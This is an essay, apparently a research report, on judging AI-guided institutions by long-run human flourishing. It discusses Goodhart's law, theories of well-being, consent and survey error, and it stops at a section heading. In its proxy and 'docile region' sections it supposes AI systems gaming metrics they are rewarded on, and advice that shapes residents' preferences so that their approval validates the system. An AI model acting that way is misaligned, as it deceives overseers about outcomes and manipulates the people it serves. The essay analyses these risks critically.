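# Long-run human flourishing as the test of AI-guided institutions: how it could be measured and how the measure can replace the goal

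## What it means to judge AI guidance by long-run flourishing

An AI guidance system is an AI system whose advice or decisions shape what an institution does, such as how a government sets its budget or how a firm organises work. Institutions mostly judge these systems by how much money they save or earn, how much people use them, or how well they score on tests of ability. Some researchers now propose long-run human flourishing as another success criterion, meaning the outcome that finally decides whether a system or an institution has done well.

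In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) describe flourishing as a condition in which all aspects of a person's life are good, including the setting in which the person lives. Nobody reaches it completely, and a person can do well in one part of life and badly in another. The long run matters because an effect can change direction. VanderWeele and Teubner give the example of companion chatbots, which may ease loneliness for a while but take up time and motivation that would otherwise go into meeting other people, so the two authors expect the later effect to be harmful. A survey of users after a month might show a benefit even if a survey ten years later would show harm.

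### Two systems in use

In September 2026 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved the Cabinet AI Advisor. The system consists of 32 specialised AI advisors, according to the Dubai Media Office's report *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each matter before ministers, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and recommend what to do. The system also tracks whether ministries carry out decisions. The prime minister described the aim as "a more efficient government, and faster and more accurate decisions".

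Another case comes from Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over. Under its WISeR pilot, patients in six states have needed advance approval for more than a dozen procedures since 1 January 2026. Private technology companies review the requests. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, invited these companies to use AI in their reviews. A human clinician must still review every refusal.

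Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota found immediate, significant declines in use of the services under review, according to the Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026). That drop alone doesn't show whether the pilot did good. Patients lost nothing if the missing treatments were useless, but if some were necessary, the health of the patients who needed them will suffer, perhaps years later.

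### Why the usual yardsticks fall short

Tests of ability are the furthest removed from people's lives. They show what a system can do, but a very able system can also pursue a poor goal more effectively. In *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), Ruan, Teubner and Bremen argue that AI enlarges the effect of whatever objective its makers and users give it, so an error in the objective matters more as the system becomes more powerful. A system can also pass safety checks by obeying a long list of prohibitions and still flatter or distract its users, as Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues point out in *Positive Alignment* (2026). They compare this with twentieth-century psychology, which became good at detecting illness but whose instruments did not specify what a good life was.

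Engagement, the time and attention that people give a product, can rise because the product is bad for them. Ruan and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, who assigned people for three weeks to chatbots that were more or less inclined to agree with them. People with the more agreeable chatbots were less satisfied with their in-person contacts afterward and more likely to return to the chatbot. A company that counted return visits would have ranked the worse product higher. The experiment was short. It also mainly compared kinds of chatbot, so it does not show how chatbots affect people who would otherwise use none.

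Governments use similar measures. At the meeting that approved the AI advisors, the Emirati cabinet also reviewed a year of digital services: more than 308 million transactions, 15.8 million app downloads and 92 percent customer satisfaction with priority services. These figures are good evidence that people use the services and that most of them like the result, but they provide almost no evidence about people's health, friendships or security.

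An organisation's profit does not measure most of its effects on people. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, is an example. In October 2025 it announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that an AI system, SKAI, had joined its board with voting rights. The fund's revenue, operating earnings and net profit for January to July 2026 all beat the plan, according to *Olzhas Bektenov chairs Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors meeting* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2026). Yet on 1 December the country's president criticised the fund for bureaucracy, inefficiency, corruption and ineffective boards, and asked it to contribute more to public welfare, as Kemelova reported in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (2026). Neither the profits nor the criticism shows whether SKAI's vote helped or hurt anyone.

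Ruan and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary service firm that introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15 percent, errors fall by 12 percent and the investment pays off, but the workers lose autonomy, financial security, contact with their team and a sense that their work is meaningful. The project would pass an ordinary appraisal, but Ruan and colleagues would send it back for redesign, for instance to add guarantees of retraining or a share of the gains.

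Ruan and colleagues offer two observations against gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. Above a moderate income, more money adds less and less to how people feel about their lives, and rich countries report growing anxiety and social fragmentation. But a smaller gain is still a gain, and the second observation does not show that growth caused the anxiety. Together, the observations are a reason not to rely on GDP alone. Ruan and colleagues treat it the same way and would keep GDP and financial return as measures of activity.

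This case against the yardsticks is in tension with other evidence Ruan and colleagues cite, which links well-being to later income and to productivity. If the link were very close, a firm could watch its profits and trust that flourishing would follow. The new criterion is worth adopting only where profit and flourishing diverge, and their detailed example of an institution where AI causes this is invented. They acknowledge that no field trial has tested their framework.

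### Who proposes flourishing instead

Much of the argument comes from Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, where the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and colleagues developed the definition above and a short survey to go with it. VanderWeele and Teubner apply it mainly to AI products and the individuals who use them. Keyun Ruan, Jonathan Teubner and John Bremen, of the advisory firm WTW, extend it to institutions and whole economies, and propose Return on Flourishing, a ratio of improvement to resources spent. According to Teubner, in *AI and Flourishing Initiative*, Ruan also leads risk economics at Alphabet-Google and founded the Happiness Foundation, Harvard's partner in its work on AI. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen and colleagues argue that developers should build systems that remain safe and also actively support flourishing, with users keeping a say in what that means. Seven of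 its sixteen authors list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, one lists OpenAI and one Anthropic, and others work at universities including Oxford, Stanford and Tufts. Several people across the two groups therefore work for companies whose products the criterion would judge, so they know the systems well but also have a stake in the form it takes.

### Proxies, targets and Goodhart's law

No instrument measures flourishing directly, so anyone who uses it as a criterion needs a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the goal. Answers to a question about life satisfaction can serve as one, and so can hospital records. Profit and test scores are also proxies when people use them to judge whether an institution does good. Judging an institution by flourishing instead therefore means using different proxies, perhaps better ones, that still have the problems all proxies have.

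The most serious of these is proxy substitution, in which a proxy replaces the goal it was chosen to track. The payment rule in the Medicare pilot shows how this can begin. The law behind the pilot allows tests of new ways to reduce spending "while preserving or enhancing the quality of care", according to the Federal Register's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025). Under the payment rule, set out in CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company can earn money when it refuses a request that does not meet Medicare's coverage rules. CMS starts from the average Medicare spending on that treatment in the region, calculates the company's share, and adjusts it for how accurate and prompt the company's decisions are. Approvals produce no savings for the company to share. The rule therefore pays directly for lower spending, while quality of care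 is represented by the accuracy of decisions under the coverage rules, which does not directly measure whether patients stay well.

To guard against this danger, CMS audits the companies, pays only once per patient for a given treatment, and withholds or takes back the money when a patient or doctor wins an appeal. Even so, Hanson reported that CMS wrote to four of the six contractors between January and March 2026 about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. The letters do not prove that the companies had made refusing treatment their aim in place of good care, since a new programme can have backlogs for more ordinary reasons.

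Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s, and researchers have since expressed versions of it mathematically. The Medicare case shows how this happens. If reviewers earn the same whatever they decide, they refuse a request when they think the treatment is wasteful, so the number of refusals is a fair guide to the amount of waste. Once refusals bring in money, reviewers have a second reason to refuse. The number then reflects both the waste and the reward, and an outsider who sees only the number cannot separate them.

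A measure is used for monitoring if people only observe it. It becomes a target when someone is rewarded for raising it, or when an AI system's training favours whatever raises it. For example, CMS says it may in future adjust payments based on additional performance metrics. If it picks one it already collects, that metric will change from a monitoring measure into a target, even though it is still calculated the same way.

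Ruan and colleagues propose using flourishing measures to monitor AI systems, as an early warning of harm that technical tests miss. They also propose making flourishing part of the objective that AI systems maximise, with more weight on it as economies grow more abundant. They see the risk in this, since they add that their framework is not a ready-made reward function and that rights and minimum levels must limit it. But the measures lose much of their value as a warning once a system is rewarded for scoring well on them.

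### A region of one million people

The government of a region of one million people might let an AI system advise it on budgets, schools and clinics, with officials free to accept or reject the advice. After thirty years, the officials would want to know whether this arrangement had made people's lives better.

Suppose the system recommends closing six village clinics and spending the money on a central hospital and primary schools, and the officials agree. Hospital waiting times fall within a year, and exam results improve within five. A retired man in one of the villages now sees a doctor less often and misses the waiting room where he used to meet his neighbours. A six-year-old with better teachers will be thirty-six when the long-run effects are judged. The early figures look good, but the officials can learn little from them about either person's life.

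To get their answer, the officials have to take six steps:

1. Define: they settle what a good life includes. They may leave out something that residents value, such as company in old age, and then fail to notice when it disappears.
2. Ask: they survey residents and collect records. The evidence can mislead them, because residents may read the same question differently and, as Ruan and colleagues warn, greater use of support services can mean either more distress or easier access to help.
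3. Combine: they turn many answers from many people into one verdict. A large gain for schoolchildren can hide a serious loss for villagers.
4. Predict: they use early results to estimate later ones, since next year's budget cannot wait thirty years. Exam results may rise without the pupils going on to lead better adult lives.
5. Attribute: they compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the AI system. Over three decades a new employer or a change in national pensions may alter lives more than the AI does, and the officials may credit or blame the wrong cause.
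6. Use: they act on the result. If budgets, careers or the AI system's own training come to depend on the score, officials and software alike may raise it in ways that do nothing for residents.

The last step also changes the earlier ones. Villagers who learn that a low score brings a clinic back have a reason to give low answers, and the head of a school that depends on its score has a reason to want high ones. The next survey will then partly reflect what people hope to gain from it, as well as how they are.

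## What counts as flourishing, and who decides

Before the officials in the region of one million people can tell whether AI guidance has improved anyone's life, they must decide what a good life includes. Philosophers call this well-being, meaning whatever is good for a person in itself. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that wealth does not qualify, because it is valuable only for what it leads to. Most philosophers follow Derek Parfit, who in 1984 sorted theories of well-being into three families, based on happiness, fulfilled desires, and a list of things that are good for people whatever they feel or want. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls this division standard but argues for a more expansive one. Researchers designed two other accounts, the capability approach and VanderWeele's six domains, for practical use.

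### Five accounts of a good life

Hedonists believe that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Jeremy Bentham, whose version is the simplest, valued an experience by its intensity and duration. On his view, the region succeeds if residents have more pleasant hours and fewer painful ones, and the village waiting room matters only as far as the retired man enjoyed his conversations there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a problem case for this view. A soul waiting to enter the world may choose either eighty years of a very fulfilling human life or the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels some faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. If only intensity and duration count, a long enough oyster life must be the better choice, yet many people would refuse it however long it lasted. John Stuart Mill replied that some pleasures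 are higher in quality than others. Critics answer that if a pleasure is better because it is noble, then nobility is also valuable, and pleasure is no longer the only good.

Desire theorists believe that a life goes well if the person gets what they want. Some of them count only informed desires, meaning what the person would want if they knew the relevant facts. On this view, the region succeeds if more residents get the shorter commute or the university place they hoped for. A desire is satisfied when the wanted thing happens, whether or not the person feels anything. Suppose a woman emigrates from one of the villages and hopes for the rest of her life that its church will stay open. It does, but she never hears about it. On the plainest version of the theory, her life has gone better, though it is hard to see how she benefited.

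On an objective-list theory, goods such as friendship, knowledge, autonomy and achievement benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Aristotle's account of eudaimonia, usually translated as happiness or flourishing, describes a life of meaningful activity in accordance with virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such accounts as a version of the objective list, while Laukkonen and colleagues put theories of virtue in a fourth family, perfectionism. Officials who took this approach would look at whether residents had learned more, made friends and grown in courage or practical wisdom. The approach has difficulty with people who have these goods but get nothing from them. If the improved schools turn a child into an excellent violinist who hates the violin, an objective-list theory still counts the achievement as good for the child.

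The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum look at what people are really able to do and be, which they call capabilities. Someone who fasts and someone who starves eat equally little, but only the person who fasts could have eaten. Nussbaum lists central capabilities, while Sen prefers to leave the choice to public discussion. For them, the region succeeds if residents can reach a doctor, learn a trade and take part in politics, even if some choose not to. The approach works less well when people leave opportunities unused. Suppose the council replaces the waiting room with a community centre and free transport, but the retired man stays at home. He has the opportunity for company but is still lonely.

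VanderWeele and Teubner's definition of flourishing is too broad to guide a budget on its own. For practical purposes they use six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. They regard financial security as a means and the other five as ends. People in almost every culture seem to value all six, and a short survey asks about each. The region succeeds if its residents do better in these domains. VanderWeele and Teubner acknowledge that the list is not exhaustive and mention an older model by the psychologist Carol Ryff that also includes autonomy and personal growth. A resident who lets the system choose her job, her home and her friends might do well in all six domains and still have lost autonomy, which only Ryff's model includes.

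The choice between these accounts makes little difference to many decisions. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out in *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025) that the main theories have fairly similar practical implications today, because money, education and health benefit people according to all of them. They expect the implications to diverge once a society can redesign the beings who live in it. An institution might face a milder version of this problem much sooner if its AI system could influence what people want.

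### A contented and docile population

Imagine that thirty years of the system's advice on schools, housing and public broadcasting have produced a cheerful, healthy and obedient population. Residents like their neighbours and rarely argue. They vote as the administration suggests, read little and seldom wonder how people live elsewhere.

A follower of Bentham has to call this a success, and so does a desire theorist if the residents are getting what they want. A theorist who counts only informed desires may hesitate, but would then have to guess what the residents would want if they knew more. An objective-list theorist would find plenty of friendship but little knowledge or autonomy, and an Aristotelian would add that nobody there gets much practice in courage or judgement.

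Capability theorists would ask whether the residents could really live differently. The libraries are open and the ballots are secret, but someone who has never learned to form their own plans may be unable to use either. The region would probably score well on VanderWeele's domains, except perhaps on character. But his definition of flourishing is broader than those domains, so he could still object that an important part of the residents' lives is not good.

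Another survey would not settle this disagreement, because everyone already agrees on how the residents feel. Laukkonen and colleagues recommend that AI developers avoid choosing a single theory of flourishing. They think the elements support one another, because virtues help people reach meaningful goals, and reaching them brings satisfaction and happiness. That is good advice as long as the elements rise together. In the docile region they have not, so the officials have to decide whether contentment makes up for shortfalls in the others.

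### Wanting only what one can get

Less extreme versions of this problem are common. In the fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Jon Elster, a social theorist, used the term adaptive preferences for wants that people have adjusted to what they can get. In *Sour grapes* (2016), the online edition of a chapter from his 1983 book, he asks why people's wants should decide between social arrangements when the arrangements may already have shaped those wants. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he was sure he would never have them, but if only wants matter, shutting him out of the vineyard does him no harm, because he no longer wants the grapes.

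Residents surveyed ten years after their village clinics close may say they don't need a doctor nearby, perhaps because the central hospital suits them better, or perhaps because they have stopped hoping for one. The answer would be the same in both cases. According to *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, Sen and Nussbaum worry especially about people who have learned to deny themselves things, because deprivation can distort how those people rate their own lives. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes this adaptation as a common reason for rejecting happiness as an account of well-being.

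A hedonist has a partial answer. If the villagers really have stopped minding, they suffer less than before, which is a gain. The hedonist's only worry is that people without much hope may understate their distress. The problem is harder for desire theorists, because they use people's wants as the standard, and the villagers' wants have changed. They can appeal to what the villagers would want with better information, but the villagers may know all the facts about clinics and still have given up.

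Other philosophers defend at least some adaptive preferences. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many are fully rational, and uses the person's own appraisal of a preference to separate good cases from bad ones. For example, a man who takes up chess after an injury ends his football career may, on reflection, be glad that he did. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses a book by Serene Khader, who wants outsiders to treat oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably among limited options. She opposes Western feminists who, in her view, portray women as mere victims of backward cultures. Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators would disregard adaptive preferences altogether.

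Caution also matters in practice, because officials who are allowed to dismiss any contented answer as adapted can justify nearly any policy. Neither satisfaction nor complaint would count against them. Asking people to appraise their own preferences works for the footballer, who remembers the life he lost, but works poorly in the docile region, where the same upbringing shaped both the preferences and the appraisal. Sometimes officials could learn more by restoring the option, for example by reopening one clinic. If villagers who had said they didn't need it filled the waiting room, their earlier answers would have been a poor guide.

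### What a longer horizon adds

Many of the people who will live with the system's advice are not yet born when the officials choose their definition, so they have no wants to satisfy and cannot answer a survey. Officials who use an objective list or a list of capabilities can at least plan for them by assuming they will need health and an education, while officials who rely on people's own reports have to wait for those reports or guess what they will be.

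Values will also change. Laukkonen and colleagues note that social setting and technology shape people's preferences and identities, and that what helps a child flourish differs from what helps an adult. The officials must therefore decide whether to judge the result by the values of today's residents or by those of the residents in thirty years. If they use the later values, the docile region passes because its people approve of it, but using today's values may preserve today's mistakes. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most people since the agricultural revolution have lived with some combination of wrongs such as slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment, and that often even the victims did not see these as wrong. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse adds that people disagree about how far a good future may depart from present values, with some thinking it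 must remain recognisably human and others thinking a great future would have to be radically different.

The size of the population depends on policy as well. Suppose that one plan for housing and childcare leads to 1 million residents with an average well-being of 7, and another leads to 1.2 million with an average of 6.5, on a scale where 0 is a life with no value for the person living it. Three views from population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes, treat the choice differently:

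- On the total view, which adds up everyone's well-being, the larger population is better, with 7.8 million points against 7 million.
- On a critical-level view, only well-being above a threshold adds value. With a threshold of 5, the smaller population is better, with 2 million points against 1.8 million.
- On a variable-value view, which combines the total and the average, the answer depends on how much each counts.

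Officials who simply compare average survey scores will prefer the smaller population, and may not notice that they have taken a side.

The order of events within a life may matter too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the view that a life which starts badly and improves is better than one which starts well and declines, even if both contain the same total well-being. If so, the officials cannot judge the move from clinics to schools just by adding up good years. They would also need to know whether it makes the villagers' lives get worse towards the end.

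Resident surveys also leave out non-human beings. If the system recommends more intensive poultry farming, wages may rise and food may become cheaper, while the hens' suffering appears in none of the six domains. VanderWeele's definition includes the natural environment as part of the setting in which people live, but this protects a river where people swim more than one that nobody visits. Laukkonen and colleagues regard a strictly human-centred definition as increasingly untenable. They want to weigh human prosperity against the interests of animals and ecosystems, and eventually perhaps those of digital minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common view is that a single account of well-being fits every individual whose life can go well or badly, which gives a hedonist who accepts it no reason to leave out the hens.

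Digital minds pose a less immediate but potentially larger problem. Moorhouse and MacAskill write that a society could err by treating digital minds that have moral status as property, or by giving votes to a fast-growing digital population that soon outnumbers humans and controls how everyone lives.

### How much a small error could cost

*No Easy Eutopia* mainly argues that one such mistake could lose most of what the future might hold, even if a society got nearly everything else right. Moorhouse and MacAskill are writing about humanity's whole future, a much larger subject than a regional budget. They define a future's value by comparing it with gambles. For example, a future is worth half as much as the best feasible one if getting it for certain would be exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

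Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live in peace, very happy and free to do almost anything that harms no one else. Most people would be delighted with it. The two argue that it could still fall far short, because its people might be wrong about the ideal size of the population, the treatment of digital minds or the nature of well-being, and might never notice. Future people might even engineer their own and their children's preferences so that mediocre circumstances satisfy them.

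*No Easy Eutopia* treats value as a product of several factors to show how a single flaw could do so much damage. An example in its notes scores six factors at 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.021 because the other scores are all multiplied by 0.03. If a future has N factors, and each takes an independent random value between 0 and 1, its expected value is (1/2)^N, or about 0.03 with five factors. A five-factor future better than three quarters of the alternatives would score only 0.034, while one in the top thousandth would reach about 0.48. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that individual lives can work in a similar way, so that someone who has everything except relief from severe depression may have a life closer to average than to excellent.

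Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that does not depend on multiplication. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, even an ideal society spread across our galaxy would achieve only about one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Some theories avoid this by putting a ceiling on value. But on the versions they find least implausible, even a tiny proportion of bad things would keep a vast civilisation far short of that ceiling.

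Carl Shulman objected in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, an online summary by MacAskill and finm (2025; finm is Moorhouse's username). He argued that if value is so fragile, people who fix one factor will still have many others wrong. They might make the future ten times more valuable and still only move it from one ten-billionth of the optimum to one billionth. By his reasoning, there is more to gain in worlds where value is less fragile, by preventing a disaster from derailing a society that would otherwise do well. MacAskill replied that Shulman would be right if there were a hundred factors but perhaps not if there were five, and that some actions might improve all the factors together.

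If the five random factors were perfectly correlated, so that they always had the same value, the expected product would rise from 0.03 to 0.17, even though each factor's average stayed the same. Another objection, from *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, is that a scale from 0 to 1 leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one full of suffering animals.

The figures come from what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a toy model, and they do not show that the factors in real lives multiply or vary independently. In an ordinary region, health, income and friendship often improve together, so the model is less alarming there. The argument about unnoticed mistakes applies more directly. Residents may be satisfied under a poor definition of flourishing, so their satisfaction cannot prove that the officials chose a good one. A participant in the *Better Futures Discussion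 Thread* suggests that, since society will probably miss such a narrow target, it should concentrate on getting better at making improvements. For the officials, this would mean giving later residents the power and knowledge to revise the definition.

### Guidance with and without consent

Anyone who defines flourishing for other people risks paternalism, or overriding their choices for their own good. VanderWeele and Teubner, for example, want companies to stop developing most or all relational chatbots because they expect these products to weaken human relationships in the long run. Yet they also cite a study in which 52 percent of teenagers regularly used AI companions. The case for intervening is stronger with minors than with adults, but it still rests on a prediction of long-term harm, and many users evidently see some benefit now.

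Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that a policy can undermine people's autonomy even when it reduces harm, and that an AI system might rest on unacknowledged assumptions about what is good, nudge its users towards a narrow set of values and present these nudges as benevolent. They reply that flourishing should be "user-authored", meaning that users choose the aims the system works towards. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which a person authorises a system to help align their immediate actions with their deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition". A gambler might ask an assistant to discourage him from betting. Another user might prefer an assistant that simply follows instructions, and both should be able to get what they chose. Laukkonen and colleagues compare this to hiring a doctor or lawyer, who uses their knowledge to guide clients but leaves the final decision to them.

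This is a good reply for an adult choosing a personal assistant, but it is much weaker for institutions. The gambler can change his settings, but the retired villager cannot keep his clinic if his neighbours accept the hospital. Medicare patients in the six pilot states did not individually agree to AI-assisted review. An employee who dislikes how an AI system organises the work can resign, though one with a mortgage may feel they have little choice but to stay.

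Elections let residents consent collectively. They can choose a government that uses the system and vote it out later, which gives officials some authority to act. But the villagers may be outvoted every time, and children cannot vote. In the docile region, even unanimous approval would be weak evidence, because the system helped form the opinions of the people who approve.

Laukkonen and colleagues propose that the legitimacy of AI in public services should depend on transparent objectives, accountable oversight and meaningful choice for users. A government can publish its definition of flourishing and let residents challenge decisions. It can also offer choice in a tutoring programme, which can pursue different aims for different pupils, but residents must share one decision about where to build a hospital. Laukkonen and colleagues prefer many centres of oversight to a single authority,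 and contrast this with China, where regulators require generative AI to follow "core socialist values". Several authorities may protect minorities better than one, but each still makes decisions that bind people who disagree.

Public deliberation can at least widen the group that writes the definition. Laukkonen and colleagues recount that the Collective Intelligence Project brought together a demographically representative group of about a thousand people to draft principles for an Anthropic model. The model trained on those principles showed less social bias and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI also surveyed more than a thousand people in several countries and changed its rules for model behaviour where public opinion differed from them, but it kept the final say and rejected some proposals as too risky.

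The officials could invite a similar group of residents to define flourishing for the region. The group would have a better claim to speak for the population than a committee of experts, although most residents would still have no part in the decision. The six-year-old at the village school would live under the definition for twelve years before she could vote on it. By then, schools designed to meet it would have influenced her opinion of it.

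## Measuring well-being by asking people

Once officials have chosen a definition of a good life, the cheapest way to apply it to a million people is to ask them. Asking is almost the only way to measure some parts of a life, such as whether the days feel worthwhile to the person living it. Pollsters have asked Americans such questions since 1959 and now ask them in most countries, so researchers know a good deal about the errors in the answers. Some of these errors distort comparisons between people or countries in the same year, while others appear only in comparisons of answers given decades apart, which a thirty-year evaluation requires.

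### The questions

Much of the international evidence comes from two questions. In the Cantril ladder, introduced by the American researcher Hadley Cantril, people picture a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is "the best possible life for you" and the bottom is the worst, and say which step they are on. The life satisfaction question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", and answers also usually run from 0 to 10. Both questions produce life evaluations, which are people's own ratings of their lives as a whole.

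The World Happiness Report ranks nearly 160 countries by the ladder, using data from Gallup's World Poll. Most official statistics agencies that measure life evaluation prefer the satisfaction question, according to *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025).

VanderWeele's flourishing survey has two questions for each of his six domains. VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Flourishing Study*, give the full wording, from which these are examples:

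| Domain | Sample question or statement | 0 means | 10 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | "In general, how happy or unhappy do you usually feel?" | extremely unhappy | extremely happy |
| Health | "How would you rate your overall mental health?" | poor | excellent |
| Meaning | "I understand my purpose in life." | strongly disagree | strongly agree |
| Character | "I am always able to give up some happiness now for greater happiness later." | not true of me | completely true of me |
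| Relationships | "I am content with my friendships and relationships." | strongly disagree | strongly agree |
| Financial security | "How often do you worry about safety, food or housing?" | all of the time | never |

If the retired man's health improves after the move to the central hospital but he misses his neighbours, his ladder answer may not change. The domain questions would show both effects. But the character items among them rely on people grading their own virtue, and a selfish man may give himself a 9.

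### The Global Flourishing Study

The largest test of these questions is the Global Flourishing Study. Researchers at Harvard and Baylor University lead it, and Gallup collects the data. It began with 202,898 people in 22 places (21 countries and Hong Kong) and later added mainland China. National samples range from 1,473 people in Turkey to 38,312 in the United States. The study is a panel, which means it follows the same people over time, whereas the Gallup World Poll interviews new people each year. The first wave took place mostly in 2023, the second in 2024 and the third in 2025, and a fourth was under way in 2026.

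Indonesia had the highest average across all twelve flourishing questions in the first wave, at 8.10, and Japan had the lowest, at 5.89. The United States scored 7.11. VanderWeele told Laine Perfas (2026), in *The things that money can't buy*, that in every wave so far people in richer countries have tended to rate their lives higher and feel more secure about money, but have scored lower than people in middle-income countries on relationships, meaning and concern for others.

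Within a country the link between money and meaning is reversed, and financially secure people tend to report more meaning than their poorer neighbours. The pattern across countries therefore does not show that making a person richer reduces their sense of purpose. VanderWeele suggests that strong community life and religious attendance may explain the high scores of countries such as Indonesia and the Philippines, though he describes part of this explanation as speculative.

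The pattern gives the regional officials a reason not to rely on one question. If the AI system's advice made the region richer and lonelier, the ladder might register only the increase in wealth. But the pattern comes from comparing countries, and survey errors damage that kind of comparison most.

### Two questions, two rankings

The two life evaluation questions in the Global Flourishing Study rank countries in only loosely similar orders, even though people answered both within minutes of each other. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* reports a rank correlation of 0.59 in its table and 0.57 in its text, where 1 means that two lists have the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. Six of the 22 places moved by more than a quarter of the ranking when the question changed.

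Egypt is the oddest case, ranking near the top on life satisfaction but near the bottom on the ladder, with averages 2.7 points apart. Egyptians' most common satisfaction answer was 10, whichever step of the ladder they chose. In Tanzania, people who put themselves on step 0 of the ladder most often answered 0 for satisfaction too, but nearly half as many answered 10.

A difference in meaning between the two questions can't alone explain the gap, because their rankings correlated at 0.92 when Gallup asked both between 2007 and 2010. Rankings also differ between surveys that ask about the same thing. Life satisfaction rankings from the Global Flourishing Study and the older World Values Survey correlate at only 0.56, while ladder rankings from Gallup and the Global Flourishing Study correlate at 0.80.

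The cause remains unknown. Interviewers in the Global Flourishing Study told people to keep thinking of the ladder when they answered the satisfaction question. This unusual instruction may have confused some of them. Some respondents may also have answered almost at random, or used only 0, 5 and 10.

The same paper is more encouraging about using life ratings to learn what improves lives. It estimates how 15 characteristics, including income, unemployment, marriage and exercise, are related to each of the two life ratings in each of 22 places. Nearly all of the 330 pairs of estimates agree closely, even in Egypt. The one strong exception is the effect of gender in Tanzania. Officials can therefore put little weight on their region's place in an international table, but more on a finding that unemployed residents rate their lives much lower than employed ones. They would also be wise to choose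 one question at the start and keep its wording and position in the questionnaire the same for thirty years.

### Telephone and web

Blanchflower, Bryson and Cui (2025) found in *An Evaluation of Biases in Wellbeing Estimates* that telephone interviews tend to produce higher well-being scores than web surveys. In the Global Flourishing Study, fifteen countries used both methods and seven of the most advanced used only the web. They add that 23 earlier papers from the study ignored the difference.

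The survey method also changes which age group looks worst off. Blanchflower and Bryson (2026), in *Wellbeing, Youth and Survey Mode*, find that young people report clearly more distress than older people in web surveys, but that the gap is much less apparent in telephone surveys. In *A critique of eight country studies using the Global Flourishing Study* (2026), Blanchflower cites a comparison across seven countries in Asia and the Middle East, where the method affected answers about feelings but not answers about pain, exercise, smoking and drinking. This suggests that embarrassment is the cause, since people have less reason to hide how often they exercise than how anxious they are.

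Part of the gap between telephone and web answers may come from differences in who answered each way, so the gap does not prove that the method changed the answers. Nobody assigned people to telephone or web at random. Gallup relied more on the telephone in poorer countries with less reliable internet, and older people were much more common in the telephone samples.

Poorer countries had more telephone interviews, which go with higher scores, so the interview method may account for some of the study's main pattern. But if the telephone raised every score equally, it would also raise life evaluation in poorer countries, and richer countries still lead on that measure. The method could create the whole pattern only if it inflated answers about meaning and relationships more than answers to the ladder question. That is possible, because it may be harder to tell a stranger that one's life has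 no purpose than to name a step on the ladder. The pattern is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

A change in survey method could also distort a region's comparison with its own past results. If its statistics office moved from telephone to web surveys in the tenth year to save money, average reported well-being might fall, and critics might blame the AI system. To guard against this, the office could randomly assign residents to the two methods for a year and measure the difference in their answers.

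### People who leave the survey

Panel surveys lose respondents over time, and those who leave often differ from those who stay. Suppose 50 residents rate their lives at 8 and another 50 at 4, for an average of 6. If 30 of those who answered 4 stop responding, the average rises to almost 6.9, even though nobody has become happier.

Blanchflower puts the loss between the first two waves of the Global Flourishing Study at 38 percent overall and 56 percent among the young. Blanchflower, Bryson and Cui (2026), in *Panel Attrition, Data Imputation and Age Patterns in Subjective Ill-being*, find that young people who first answered on the web were especially likely to disappear. The three economists tried three repairs:

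- They gave more weight to people who stayed but resembled those who had left.
- They estimated the missing answers from everything else they knew about each person.
- They reused each person's answer from the first wave.

With these corrections, distress declined with age in both waves. An analyst who had not made them would have missed the decline in the second wave and might have concluded that young people were recovering, when many of the unhappy ones had dropped out of the survey.

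The study team counted 14,802 people who missed the second wave but came back for the third, and *Cohort update* describes a mid-year survey meant to keep people in the study. But even a panel that lost only 5 percent of its members a year would have about a fifth of them left after thirty years. None of the repairs works well over that long a period, and the last would reuse an answer a woman gave as a child as her answer at thirty-six. The officials would need to recruit new residents every few years, which would keep the survey representative but mean that it no longer followed the same people from the beginning.

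### What one person means by a seven

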